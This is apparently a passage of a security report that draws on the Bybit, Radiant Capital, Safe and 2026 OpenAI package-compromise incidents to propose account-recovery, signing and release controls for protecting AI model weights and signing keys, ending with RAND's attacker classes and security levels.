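Clorox had written rules for resets, but its agents were apparently able to reset accounts without following them. For staff who can reach signing keys or model weights, the reset system itself should refuse to proceed until each step is complete. A suitable procedure has six steps, with illustrative waiting times:

1. *Call back.* The agent ends the call and phones the employee on a number already in the personnel records. The help desk can't edit that number, and the system doesn't accept one that has changed in the past month. At Clorox, this call would probably have reached the real employee.
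2. *Check identity.* The employee visits an office with an identity document, or uses a spare security key they registered earlier. A manager's name or an employee number doesn't count. A video call is a weaker substitute, because AI tools can imitate faces and voices.
3. *Get the manager's approval.* The manager speaks to the employee and then approves the request with their own security key. This is a form of two-person approval, and it means that deceiving one help-desk agent isn't enough.
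4. *Notify the old device.* The system immediately alerts the employee's existing phone, laptop and email, and lets the employee stop the request.
5. *Wait one working day.* An employee who still has their key then has time to see the alert. Counting only working days makes it harder for an attacker to exploit a weekend, and requests during a holiday should wait until someone has reached the employee.
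6. *Restore limited access.* The system cancels the old credentials and sessions. For the next week, the employee can read email and do ordinary work but can't sign releases, reset other accounts or reach the weights.

Each step can fail. A criminal may persuade a phone company to move the employee's number to another phone, and a thief who has the old device can ignore the alert or cancel the real employee's request. A cancelled request should therefore go to an in-person check. The procedure also can't detect a fraudulent hire, because the person who answers the phone and comes to the office is the person the company hired.

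The limits in step 6 matter most if the earlier steps fail. The attacker at Clorox went from one employee's account to a more powerful one within a day. With those limits, an attacker who fools everyone in this procedure would still have to go unnoticed for a week before reaching anything critical.

### The cost of locking out genuine staff

Most people who ask for a reset are genuine, and a strict procedure keeps them from working. If 200 employees have sensitive access and each loses or breaks a security key once every two years, there would be 100 recoveries a year. With a one-day wait for each recovery, the group would lose at most 100 of its about 44,000 working days a year. The week of limited access would add to this, though employees could still do some of their work.

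An employee who has a registered spare key can log in without a reset, cancel the lost key and order a replacement. If spares cover 90 of the 100 cases, only ten employees a year have to go through the full reset procedure. Employees have to keep the spare separately from the main key.

Averages don't show the worst case, which is an engineer locked out during a serious failure. The pressure to skip steps is greatest then, so an attacker can invent an emergency to exploit it. A company should give several people the access needed for urgent repairs, so that a colleague can take over while the engineer waits.

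It may also want an emergency account in case nobody can log in normally. Exempting that account from automatic blocking is risky, since an exempt account let the data out in the first Teams intrusion. Companies are tempted to do it anyway because a false alarm could make an outage worse. It is safer to keep two emergency accounts, require two people to open either one, and alert the security team whenever someone does. Defender or a similar system can then block one account without shutting the company out of the other.

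## Bybit and Radiant Capital: hardware signers who approved false transactions

Requiring several people to approve an action protects a company when an attacker deceives one of them, but not when the same deception works on all of them. In two cryptocurrency thefts, attackers got past what is probably the strongest arrangement in common use, in which several people each hold a separate hardware-protected key that needs a PIN and a button press. Radiant Capital, a lending service, lost about $50 million in October 2024. Bybit, a Dubai-based exchange, lost about $1.5 billion in February 2025 in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record.

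According to the published investigations, the keys' real owners approved the transactions in both cases, but their devices signed something different from what their computers showed, so the attackers didn't need to copy a key.

### How multi-signature approval works

Anyone who can sign with an ordinary cryptocurrency wallet's private key can spend the money in it. A multi-signature wallet is instead controlled by a smart contract (a program that runs on the blockchain), which has a list of authorised signers. One signer proposes a transaction, others add their signatures, and the contract carries it out once it has enough signatures. Bybit required signatures from three of its six signers, according to Cyfrin Updraft, a training site for blockchain developers. Radiant required three of eleven, according to the security firm Halborn. Signers at both companies proposed and approved transactions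 on a website called Safe{Wallet} and signed them with hardware wallets, which are small devices with a screen and buttons.

The contract checks that the signatures are valid and belong to the transaction, but it can't check what the signers meant to approve.

### From a developer's laptop to Safe's website

The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to a North Korean operation it calls TraderTraitor. The attackers started at Safe, the company behind the website. Elastic's *Bit ByBit* combines several investigations into a timeline:

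- *4 February.* A Safe developer ran what looked like a stock-trading program, which infected their Mac. The attackers probably tricked the developer into downloading it, but investigators don't know how.
- *5 February.* The attackers entered Safe's account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, using the developer's session tokens. They spent most of the next two weeks exploring it.
- *19 February.* They altered a script on Safe's website.
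- *21 February.* Bybit's signers used the website, and the attackers took control of the wallet.

heise online's *Billion-dollar coup* dates the alteration to 17 February. The later date is better supported, because an archived copy of the website and the file's own modification time both point to the 19th. Elastic lists the 17th as the day investigators saw the attackers' control traffic in AWS.

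Safe already required a second person to check changes to its product, but an attacker could avoid that check by writing directly to the AWS storage from which customers' browsers load the website. The altered script was in that storage, and the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) says the investigation found no vulnerability in the source code.

To close this gap, a company can let only its release system write to the live website, and only after two people approve the release. It can also have a separate system compare the live files with the approved ones. The altered script was online for about two days, long enough for an hourly comparison to run nearly 50 times. The comparison system needs its own credentials, or an intruder in the cloud account could switch it off.

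### What Bybit's signers approved

Bybit was making a routine transfer from a cold wallet, which it kept offline for safety, to a wallet for everyday use. The altered script acted only on transactions from Bybit's wallet and a second wallet that probably belonged to the attackers, so other customers saw nothing unusual.

Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct what the script did each time a Bybit signer approved the transfer:

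1. It saved a copy of the transfer the signer intended.
2. It replaced the transfer with the attackers' transaction and sent that for signing.
3. The signer approved the request on the hardware wallet.
4. The script attached the resulting signature to the saved copy, so the website continued to show the intended transfer.

The next signer therefore saw an ordinary transfer awaiting approval, and the script made the substitution again. Safe's server could have detected the substitution because the signature didn't match the transfer it came with. Safe has since added a check for this mismatch.

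The attackers' transaction called a function named "transfer" with an amount of zero, so it moved no money. It also made Bybit's wallet run the attackers' code as if it were the wallet's own, and that code replaced the program controlling the wallet. Once the attackers had three signatures, they submitted the transaction themselves, then used their new program to take 401,347 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain.

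Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last to sign. Cyfrin Updraft reports that he checked the website's address and the transfer's destination on his computer. Both looked correct because he was on Safe's real website and the script displayed the intended transfer. He admitted he "didn't check fully" what his hardware wallet showed. About 30 minutes after signing, he got an emergency call about the theft.

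The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) summarises an interim report by Sygnia, a security company that investigated the theft. Sygnia found the altered script in the browser caches of all the computers used for signing, but no other sign of a break-in to Bybit's systems. Two minutes after the theft, the attackers put clean files back on Safe's website.

### Radiant's infected computers

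The attack on Radiant began on 11 September 2024, when someone posing as a former contractor contacted a developer on Telegram. The Record's *North Korean hackers behind $50 million crypto heist of Radiant Capital* describes the message as a request to read a report, with a link to a ZIP file. The file contained Mac malware. SecurityWeek adds that the developer forwarded the file to colleagues for feedback, which infected several more computers. Mandiant attributed this attack to North Korea too.

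Five weeks later, Radiant's signers approved what appeared to be a routine change. Malware on their computers displayed that change on Safe's website but sent a different transaction to their hardware wallets. The Block reports that the transaction transferred ownership to the attackers, who could then alter and drain the lending contracts. Hacken's *Radiant’s Automated Incident Response Was Not Ready for Access Control Attack* puts the direct loss at $48 million. The attackers took another $5–6 million from users who had given Radiant's contracts standing permission to move their money.

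As precautions, Radiant's developers worked in different places and simulated transactions in Tenderly, a service that predicts a transaction's effects. But an infected computer can send a simulator false data. The malware could have sent the harmless transaction to Tenderly and the malicious one to the hardware wallet.

The Record's *Crypto platform Radiant Capital says $50 million in digital coins stolen* reports that the only warnings were "minor glitches and error messages". Users tend to dismiss these, as they do failed passkey logins. The Daily Hodl's *DeFi Platform Radiant Capital Shutting Down Following $50,000,000 Hack* (2026) reports that Radiant never fully recovered and announced in June 2026 that it was closing.

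### Why three signers were no safer than one

At Bybit, the attackers deceived signers through a supplier's website. The signers' computers were otherwise clean, so a signer who prepared the transfer with different software on the same laptop would probably have signed the right transaction. Different software might not have been any safer at Radiant, because the malware was on the signers' own computers and could interfere with that software too. A signer there needed a separate, clean device.

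Three signatures are much harder to obtain than one only if the attacker has to deceive each signer separately. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising any one signer's computer. If the attempts are independent, the chance of compromising all three is 0.1%. But if all three signers rely on a single website that the attacker has a 10% chance of altering, the chance of showing all three a false transaction is 10%.

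Radiant's attacker had eleven signers to target, although the signers didn't share one compromised website. Halborn blames the large number of signers combined with the low requirement of three signatures. If an attacker has an independent 20% chance of infecting each computer, the chance of infecting at least three is 38% with eleven signers but only 6% with five. Requiring six of the eleven signatures would reduce the chance of infecting enough computers to about 1%, though urgent changes would take longer to approve.

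These figures are illustrative and assume independent infections. At Radiant, one developer passed the malware to others, so the real odds were worse. A company can make infections more independent by choosing signers from different teams and giving each signer a computer used only for signing.

### Blind signing

In both thefts, the hardware wallets received the malicious transactions and had screens that the attackers didn't control. The signers approved the transactions because what those screens showed was hard or impossible to understand. This is called blind signing. The device displays a code or raw data that the user can't interpret, and the user approves it, assuming it matches the computer screen.

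Some hardware wallets show only a hash of a Safe transaction. Others support EIP-712, a standard for displaying the data in labelled fields. Rivas and colleagues compared how the intended and malicious Bybit transactions would look in those fields, and found them easy to confuse. Both consisted mostly of long strings of digits and letters. One field contained a further instruction to another program, and EIP-712 doesn't translate such instructions.

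The most important clue was the operation type field, which had changed from 0 to 1. A value of 1 meant the wallet would run outside code as its own. A signer who knew this still might not have objected, because Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction of the same type in January.

Andrew Fierman of the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis says in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* that Bybit's signers approved the transaction without verifying the full details on the device. Zhou's admission supports this, but a full check might not have helped, since the details were so hard to read. Radiant's signers may have had even less to check. OneKey's *One PDF, $50M Gone* claims that their Ledger devices couldn't interpret Safe transactions at all, though OneKey sells a competing hardware wallet.

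### Showing the recipient, the action and the consequence

A better device would have shown Bybit's signers a message such as "Replace the program that controls this wallet with one from an unknown address. The new program's owner will be able to withdraw everything." Any of the three signers could have understood that and refused to sign.

The device has to derive this message from the data it is about to sign. If it displays a description supplied by the computer, malware can supply a false one. The device must therefore be able to interpret every kind of action it may sign, and it should refuse to sign anything it can't interpret.

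That is practical only if the list of permitted actions is short. Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit needed little more than ordinary transfers and could have used a simpler contract that supported nothing else. Its hardware wallets could then have displayed each transfer clearly, and no signature could have made the contract run outside code. This is a stronger defence than asking signers to read more carefully, because it still works when they are tired or in a hurry. Bybit would have needed a separate, slower procedure for changing the contract.

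An AI developer can apply the same design to software releases and exports of model weights. The entries in this table are examples:

| What the device shows | Software release | Weight export |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | All customers who use the desktop app | A named partner's storage account |
| Action | Publish version 4.2 of the app, with its file fingerprint | Copy a named model, 800 gigabytes |
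| Consequence | Customers' computers will install this file automatically | The partner will hold a copy that the company can't recall |

The file fingerprint is a hash of the finished program. Nobody can tell from a hash whether a program contains malware, so approving a fingerprint with nothing to compare it to is another form of blind signing. The company can build the program a second time on a separate system and have the device compare the two fingerprints. A mismatch would mean that someone had altered one of the builds. This works only if the same source code always produces exactly the same file, which can take considerable engineering work. The comparison also can't detect malicious code in the source, because both builds would include it.

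For a weight export, the transfer system has to enforce what the device displayed. It should send only the named model to the approved destination and stop at the approved amount. Otherwise, an intruder could get approval to send a small test file and then send the weights. Two-person approval for access to weights, which Anthropic uses, also depends on both people seeing what they are authorising.

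### Automatic checks and waiting periods

A company can also have software check each transaction against fixed rules, such as a list of permitted destinations. Rivas and colleagues suggest such a service for Bybit. Inspecting transactions on Bybit's own network would not have been enough, because the contract accepted signed transactions from anyone and the attackers could submit theirs directly. One solution is to give the service its own key and make its signature mandatory. The service should run on separate systems and decode the transaction itself, because it would otherwise depend on the same false information as the human signers.

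According to Radiant Capital's *Post-mortem*, the company introduced a 72-hour waiting period for changes to its contracts after the theft. Such a delay gives staff time to notice an unexpected change of ownership, provided that someone reviews pending changes from a clean computer and can cancel them.

Three days is a reasonable wait for most weight exports but far too long for an urgent security update. An AI developer could therefore delay exports for the full three days and release urgent updates to a small group of users first.

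Stolen money, unlike stolen weights, can sometimes be recovered. In early March 2025, Zhou said more than 77% of the stolen funds were still traceable (The Hacker News, *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist*, 2025). In August 2026, Bybit announced a lawsuit against North Korea and a court order freezing some of the stolen assets (Bybit, 2026).

### Why a second factor didn't protect Safe's AWS account

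Safe required its developers to log in to AWS with MFA every 12 hours. After each login, AWS issued temporary credentials, including a session token, that programs could use without repeating MFA. The attackers waited for the developer to log in and then used those credentials. A stronger second factor would not have stopped them, because the login was genuine.

This is session-token theft. Google Cloud describes another group, UNC1069, that also collects session tokens from infected computers to steal money.

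The attackers also tried to register their own MFA device, which could have given them lasting access. Elastic attributes their failure to an AWS rule that stops temporary credentials from changing MFA settings without proof of an MFA login. The attackers therefore still depended on the developer's sessions, and heise online reports that they had to fit their activity around the developer's working hours. Sykipot's operators had the same problem with smart cards.

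### Short lifetimes

Shortening a token's lifetime from 12 hours to one gives a thief less time to use it. If the company removes the malware at noon, a token copied at 11:30 might work until 12:30 instead of late in the evening.

But malware that stays on the computer can copy each new token as it arrives. Fourteen days passed between the attackers' first use of Safe's AWS account and the change to Safe's website, so no single 12-hour token could have covered the whole period. One-hour tokens would have forced the attackers to collect replacements more often, but malware can automate that.

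Very short token lifetimes also make work harder for developers. If they have to touch a security key every hour, they may start approving prompts by habit, which makes a false prompt more likely to succeed. A company can avoid this by renewing tokens automatically, but then it needs other proof that the renewal request comes from the right computer.

### Tokens bound to a device key

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) provide that proof for websites. When a user logs in, the browser creates a key pair, with the private key in the computer's TPM where possible, and the website stores the public key. The website then issues cookies that last only a few minutes. Before a cookie expires, the browser signs a challenge with the private key to get a new one. A thief who copies the cookie to another computer can use it until it expires but can't renew it.

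Google announced DBSC in 2024 and has been introducing it in Chrome since, starting with Windows. A user is protected only if both the browser and the website support it. DBSC covers only browser cookies. The attackers probably used AWS credentials intended for command-line programs, and if so, DBSC on AWS's website would not have protected those credentials. An AI developer has to check separately how its cloud tools, code repositories and internal programs protect their tokens.

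Device binding leaves the malware on the device, where it can copy a new cookie whenever the browser renews one, or send its own requests through the logged-in browser.

### Network restrictions

A company can configure its cloud account to accept requests only from its own network. This might have stopped the attackers at Safe, at least temporarily. The Hacker News reports that they used the developer's AWS account through ExpressVPN, a commercial service that hides a user's internet address. Their requests were also labeled as coming from Kali Linux, a system designed for security testing, which should have been easy to spot unless the developer normally used it too.

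Staff who work from home or travel usually reach the approved network through an encrypted connection from their laptop. An attacker who controls the laptop can use that connection to send requests from an approved address. Restricting access to approved addresses still limits the attacker to times when the laptop is on and connected, and it gives the laptop's security software more activity to detect.

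### When the attacker stays on the original computer

All three defences work best against an attacker who takes the token elsewhere:

| Defence | Attacker uses a copied token on another computer | Attacker works from the original computer |
|---|---|---|
| Short lifetime | Access ends when the token expires, unless the attacker gets a new one | Fails, because the attacker can use each new token |
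| Token bound to a device key | Access ends within minutes if the token is a short-lived cookie | Fails, because the computer can renew the session |
| Network restriction | Blocks the attacker outside the approved network | Fails, because the request comes from an approved address |

They are still worth using, because they make the attacker keep malware running on a computer that the company can monitor, isolate and erase. To limit the damage before the company isolates the computer, it has to restrict what the session can do. A developer's everyday session could read the live website's files but not change them. Publishing a change would then require approval on separate devices that show the product, version and fingerprint, so stealing the developer's token would not be enough to alter the website.

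## OpenAI's app-signing certificates and the compromised packages of 2026

At Safe, attackers used one developer's sessions to alter a live website. In spring 2026, malicious code reached OpenAI twice within six weeks through open-source packages, which its developers and build systems download routinely. Both times, the code ran where it could access the material OpenAI uses to sign its apps.

An open-source package is free software that other programs build on. JavaScript developers mostly get packages from a registry called npm, and one package often depends on many others. An automated build may therefore download and run new code that nobody at the company has read.

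### The signing job that ran malicious Axios

On 31 March, an attacker published malicious versions of Axios, a package that programs use to send web requests. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), a job in the company's Mac app-signing process downloaded and ran one of them. The job used GitHub Actions, a service that builds, tests and releases software automatically.

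The job had access to a signing certificate and to credentials for notarization, Apple's malware check. OpenAI used them for ChatGPT Desktop, the Codex app, Codex CLI and Atlas. A certificate is public, so the danger was that the malware could copy the matching private key.

OpenAI concluded that the malware had "likely not" taken the certificate, based on when the malware ran, when the job loaded the certificate, and the order of the job's steps. It didn't publish the timings, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. OpenAI still treated the certificate as compromised and replaced it.

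It blamed two settings. The job referred to a reusable component by a floating tag, a label that the component's owner can move to different code at any time, instead of a commit hash, which would have fixed the exact code. The job also set no minimum age for package releases, so it accepted a version that was at most a few hours old.

### Two infected devices in May

OpenAI planned to revoke the old certificate on 8 May. On 11 May, an attacker published malicious versions of packages from TanStack, which makes tools for building web applications. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that malware on two employees' devices accessed some of the source code repositories those employees could open.

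The malware stole what OpenAI calls "limited credential material" from the repositories. The repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's iOS, macOS and Windows apps, and OpenAI includes Android in its answers to users' questions. OpenAI doesn't make clear whether the stolen credentials included signing keys, or whether the repositories held the private keys themselves. It replaced the certificates for all four platforms.

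| | Axios, 31 March | TanStack, 11 May |
|---|---|---|
| Where the malware ran | A signing job on GitHub Actions | Two employees' devices |
| Signing material exposed | The certificate and notarization credentials for Mac apps | Certificates for Mac, Windows, iOS and Android apps |
| Theft OpenAI confirmed | None | Some credentials, which it didn't specify |
| Misuse OpenAI found | None | None |
| Planned revocation of the Mac certificate | 8 May | 12 June |

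After the Axios incident, OpenAI had started to introduce a minimum release age and software that checks where packages come from. The two devices hadn't yet received the new settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download. DigiCert's ENDPOINT2 also lacked a control that the company had already chosen. A company introducing such controls in stages should start with the people and jobs that can reach signing keys.

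These findings are OpenAI's own. It hired an outside forensics firm each time but didn't name the firm in either statement. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes how that company, which was also affected, gave Mandiant access to its logs for an independent audit. Naming the auditor gives customers somewhat more reason to trust a company's account of its own breach.

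### How the attackers took over the Axios maintainer's computer

Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer of Axios, published an account of the attack, and Solar Designer (2026) copied it to a security mailing list in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*. About two weeks before the malicious release, someone posing as the founder of a real company contacted Saayman and invited him to a Slack workspace. The workspace had the company's branding, links to its LinkedIn posts, and what he presumes were fake profiles of its staff and of other open-source maintainers.

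The attackers then scheduled a Microsoft Teams meeting, which several people seemed to attend. Saayman saw a message saying that something on his computer was out of date. He assumed it had to do with Teams and installed the missing item, which was a remote access trojan that gave the attackers control of his computer.

In *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*, Google researchers Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026) attribute the attack to UNC1069, the North Korea-linked group that also steals session tokens from infected computers. They base this on similarities in the malware and on servers the group had used before. They report that the newer of the two affected Axios version lines normally gets over 100 million downloads a week.

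Saayman was one of many targets. In Adventures in Nodeland's *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026), a maintainer of Node.js software describes a similar Slack invitation, followed by a request to install "review software" from a direct link. He was busy and the request felt odd, so he didn't install it. He admits he might have on a quieter day.

### Why a second login factor didn't prevent publication

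Saayman had two-factor authentication on his npm account and at first couldn't explain the break-in. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) records his early guess that the attacker had used a recovery code. In an early report, VentureBeat instead blamed an old, long-lived publishing token that the project had never retired.

He later gave a simpler explanation. Adventures in Nodeland quotes him as saying the attacker had enough access to take over his browser by "lifting sessions or cookies". As with Safe's AWS account, a stolen session would have let the attacker in without a new second-factor check.

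OpenSourceMalware reports that, in early 2026, anyone with a valid npm session cookie could change the account's email address, create new tokens or turn off two-factor authentication. Datadog found that the email address on Saayman's account had changed to one the attacker controlled. That change is consistent with a stolen session but doesn't rule out the other explanations. If npm had required a touch on a security key for every release and every account change, the attacker would have had to trick Saayman again.

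The attacker also controlled Saayman's GitHub account and used it to delete other people's warnings. Another maintainer couldn't lock the attacker out because his account had fewer permissions than Saayman's. He had to ask npm to remove the malicious versions, and npm did so about three hours after they first appeared. An AI developer should ensure that at least two people can suspend any account that can publish software, including the one with the most permissions.

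### A release job that published malware

Many projects now use trusted publishing, in which npm accepts releases from a named automated job. The job gets a short-lived credential each time it runs, so attackers have no permanent token to steal. npm also records which job produced the package.

A build that required this record would have rejected the malicious version of Axios. Datadog found that the attacker published that version directly from Saayman's account, while the previous one came from the project's trusted job. Adventures in Nodeland argues that the record would not have helped, because the attacker was acting as the real maintainer. The attacker did also have Saayman's GitHub account, and might have been able to start the trusted job instead.

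The malicious TanStack packages did have the right record. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) confirms that the attacker used the project's legitimate trusted-publishing link to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within about six minutes.

According to TanStack's own account, reproduced in traeai's *Postmortem*, the attacker got malicious code into stored files that the release job reused. The code ran inside the job and obtained a publishing credential. Tests then failed, so the job skipped its publishing step, but the malware used the credential to publish the packages itself. TanStack had given the whole job permission to publish, and nobody had to approve individual releases.

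The failed tests helped outside researchers notice the attack within about 20 minutes. TanStack had no alerts of its own, and admits that a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

A company that waited a day before accepting any new package version would have avoided both attacks, because researchers exposed each of them within hours. The wait also delays urgent security fixes, so the company needs a quick way to approve exceptions. A one-day wait doesn't protect against malware that takes longer than a day to discover.

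### What a thief could do with the certificate

Mac developers who distribute apps outside Apple's App Store sign them with a certificate that Apple issues. Apple says the signature proves that nobody has tampered with the software since the developer signed it. Anyone who stole OpenAI's private key could sign a fake ChatGPT app, and a Mac would identify OpenAI as its developer.

Notarization adds a separate check. The developer sends the finished app to Apple, which scans it for known malware and issues a ticket if it finds none. The developer usually attaches the ticket to the app so that the Mac can check it offline. By default, macOS blocks a downloaded app that has a valid signature but no ticket.

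The notarization scan looks for known malware, so new malware might pass. A user can also override the block, and someone posing as technical support could talk them through it. Notarization applies only to Macs, so it would not stop a fake Windows app.

Because signing and notarization are independent, Apple lets anyone in an app's distribution chain submit it for notarization. A thief with the signing key might therefore not need OpenAI's notarization credentials. OpenAI worked with Apple to block new notarizations of anything signed with the old certificate, whoever submitted it.

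Apple also keeps a record of each notarization. OpenAI reviewed every notarization of software signed with its old certificates and found nothing unexpected. This is better evidence than a lack of user reports, because a thief couldn't get a fake app notarized without leaving a record. The review doesn't rule out a fake app that the thief signed but never submitted to Apple.

### Why revocation forces genuine users to update

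If a thief used the key, the signatures would be as valid as OpenAI's own. macOS couldn't distinguish between them, so revoking the certificate affects every app signed with it. OpenAI warned that macOS would block new downloads and first launches of its genuine older apps, and that existing copies might stop working. To avoid this, it signed new versions with a new certificate and asked Mac users to install them before the deadline.

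In 2020, Apple mistakenly revoked the certificate of Charlie Monroe, an independent Mac developer, without warning. 9to5Mac (2020) reports that he woke to an inbox full of complaints that his apps wouldn't launch, and for several hours didn't know whether he still had a business.

Apple says it can also revoke the notarization ticket of a single malicious app without affecting the developer's other apps. The Eclectic Light Company asked in *Last Week on My Mac* (2020) why Apple hadn't done this in Monroe's case. Revoking a ticket is enough when a developer has released one bad app, but a thief who has the key can sign another.

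OpenAI gave Mac users about a month to update after each incident. This was reasonable, because the block on notarization already stopped most of what a thief could do, and OpenAI had found no fake apps. It also promised to revoke the certificate sooner if one appeared. DigiCert couldn't wait, because criminals were already using its certificates on malware.

The delay creates a risk because a public deadline gives scammers a believable reason to send people fake updates. OpenAI told users to update only inside the app or from its official pages, and to ignore installers sent by email or message.

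### A safer release path

At OpenAI in March, one job downloaded outside code and also had access to the signing certificate. A safer design separates those two tasks and adds checks between them:

1. *Build without the key.* A temporary machine builds the app from reviewed source code. It holds no signing key, no notarization credentials and no password that could retrieve them. Malware in a package could still alter the app, but it couldn't steal the certificate.
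2. *Pin the dependencies.* The build uses exact versions of every package and component, identified by hash, and rejects any that are too new. Pinning only the component that OpenAI identified by a floating tag might not have been enough if that component still fetched the latest Axios. In axios' *Security policy*, the maintainers also recommend turning off install scripts in builds that handle secrets, because these scripts run as soon as a package arrives.
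3. *Send the app to a separate signing service.* The service keeps the key in secure hardware and has its own administrators. It never installs packages or runs the app it is signing.
4. *Check the exact file.* The service computes the file's hash itself. It confirms that the build system produced this file from an approved version of the source code, that a second build gave the same result, and that the app's name and version are the expected ones. It then signs only that file.
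5. *Get approval from a second device.* Two people approve the release on devices they don't use for email or programming. Each device shows the product, version and file hash.
6. *Record the release in a public log.* The company publishes the hash of every file it signs in a log that nobody can quietly edit. The app's updater refuses any file that isn't listed, and monitoring software raises an alert for an entry that doesn't match a planned release.
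7. *Rehearse revocation.* Staff practise replacing the certificate, signing every app again and getting users to update. They measure how many people still have the old version after a week and after a month.

The log doesn't protect someone who downloads a fake app from a scammer's website, because macOS doesn't check the log and the download doesn't go through the company's updater. The log can still help researchers quickly establish that the company didn't release the file through its normal process.

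Rehearsals needn't add much work. The Eclectic Light Company reports that Apple now issues developer certificates valid for only one year, so a company has to replace them regularly anyway and can practise the whole procedure when it does.

Separate certificates can also reduce the number of users who have to update. In *Signing certificates stolen in data breach*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer describes creating new certificates for an outside signing platform he was wary of. Thieves later stole them from the platform, but he had signed all his released software with different certificates that he kept offline, so revoking the stolen ones would not affect his users. A company with several apps could also use more than one key to sign them, as far as the platform's rules allow.

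### What one hijacked laptop can do at each step

Suppose an attacker takes over the laptop of a developer who can change the app's source code but doesn't administer the release systems. The attacker can do everything the developer can do from that laptop.

| Step | What the attacker can do | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Submit malicious source code in the developer's name | A colleague has to review it on another computer |
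| Dependencies | Propose a malicious package as an update | The build rejects packages that are too new, and a colleague reviews the change |
| Signing service | Try to log in | The developer has no account there |
| File check | Submit an altered app built on the laptop | Its hash doesn't match the approved build |
| Approval | Request a release and pressure colleagues to hurry | Two people see the request on separate devices |
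| Public log | Nothing useful | The attacker can't remove or change an entry |
| Revocation | Falsely report that the key is stolen | Two people have to confirm the report before revoking anything |

A false revocation could stop the company's apps from working for millions of people, so it deserves the same protection as a release.

The attacker's best chance is to get malicious source code past the reviewer, because the result would then pass every later step. The two builds would match, the approvers would see the correct hash, and the log would contain a proper entry. Reviewers should therefore look most closely at changes to the release process and the list of packages, where one changed line can add a large amount of new code.

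An administrator's laptop is more dangerous, because if one administrator can relax the signing service's rules, an attacker who takes over that laptop can have any file signed. Changes to those rules should also need a second person's approval, and the service should notify the security team of each one. The company can apply the same rule to the jobs themselves. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that TanStack has since removed the unsafe job settings, pinned its components to exact hashes and tightened its publishing controls.

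### Why moving the key to a cloud service isn't enough

Cloud providers offer key services that hold a private key in secure hardware and sign data for authorised programs. Moving a signing key from a repository or build job into such a service improves security because malware can no longer copy the key.

If the build job is allowed to request any signature, malware inside the job could use the key service to sign a fake ChatGPT app. The service typically receives only a hash, so it can't inspect the app it is signing.

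TanStack's attacker did a lot of damage without stealing a permanent npm token, using a genuine, short-lived credential instead. The Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy* recommends replacing personal tokens in release jobs with narrower ones that expire after an hour. That wouldn't have stopped TanStack's attacker, who was already inside the job and needed only six minutes.

A key service's log can reveal misuse afterwards. If the company released 11 files in a week and the service made 12 signatures, someone has to explain the extra one. A complete log may also let the company show that no unauthorised signatures exist and avoid revoking the certificate. However, somebody has to compare the two numbers, and the comparison won't catch malware that replaces a real release with a false one, because the count stays the same.

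To fix this, only the signing service, and not the build job, should have permission to use the key. The service should fetch the finished file, run its checks and compute the hash before it requests a signature from the cloud provider. Malware in the build job can then submit a file for release but can't choose what the key signs.

The same design matters for keys that sign login tokens. A job that can get any token signed could create one for an employee with access to model weights, without needing that employee's laptop, PIN or security key.

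## RAND's security levels for model weights

The level of security that model weights need depends on who wants to steal them. Controls that keep out a lone criminal may barely slow an intelligence agency with a hundred people working on the theft. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Sella Nevo and five colleagues, divides attackers into five classes and describes a matching security level for each.

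The levels are a proposal by RAND, a non-profit research organisation in the US, which calls them "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" (RAND, 2024). Much of the later work on protecting weights still uses them.

### How weights differ from a signing key

A signing key takes up a few kilobytes at most, while RAND assumed that a leading model's weights take up terabytes. Malware can send out a key in a single message, but copying one terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than two hours, and the company can watch for the transfer or limit it. Many experts also think an attacker couldn't extract a whole model through a side channel, such as a chip's power consumption, because side channels leak so little data. A side channel could still reveal the short key that decrypts the weights.

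Encrypting the stored weights protects them only until someone runs the model. They are then exposed, because they have to be in the memory of many processors.

The model's answers also reveal some information about the weights, whereas signatures from a sound scheme don't reveal the key. RAND cites researchers who recovered one component of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access. An attacker can also train a new model to imitate the answers, a technique called distillation.

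The biggest difference is that a company can have a stolen signing certificate revoked, but not a stolen copy of the weights. The thief needs only computers to run the model and a description of its architecture, and RAND thinks they might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that many of a model's safeguards are in the weights, so a thief could remove those safeguards and pass on the altered model. The stolen copy becomes less valuable as newer models overtake it, but if the model is already dangerous, it could still be used to cause harm.

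### Interviews, attack routes and scores

RAND interviewed 32 experts, though the report's conclusion gives the number as 31. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. The others included six government security specialists and two experts on insider threats.

RAND used the interviews and published cases to list 38 routes an attacker could use to get closer to the weights. It included a route if it found a real attack that had used that route, if most of the experts who commented thought the route was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that weren't public. The routes range from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the data centre.

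The experts then scored how feasible each route was for each class of attacker:

| Class | Resources for one operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3, criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million, or an insider with far less money but access to sensitive systems | SL3 |
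| OC4, standard operations by leading state agencies and similar groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

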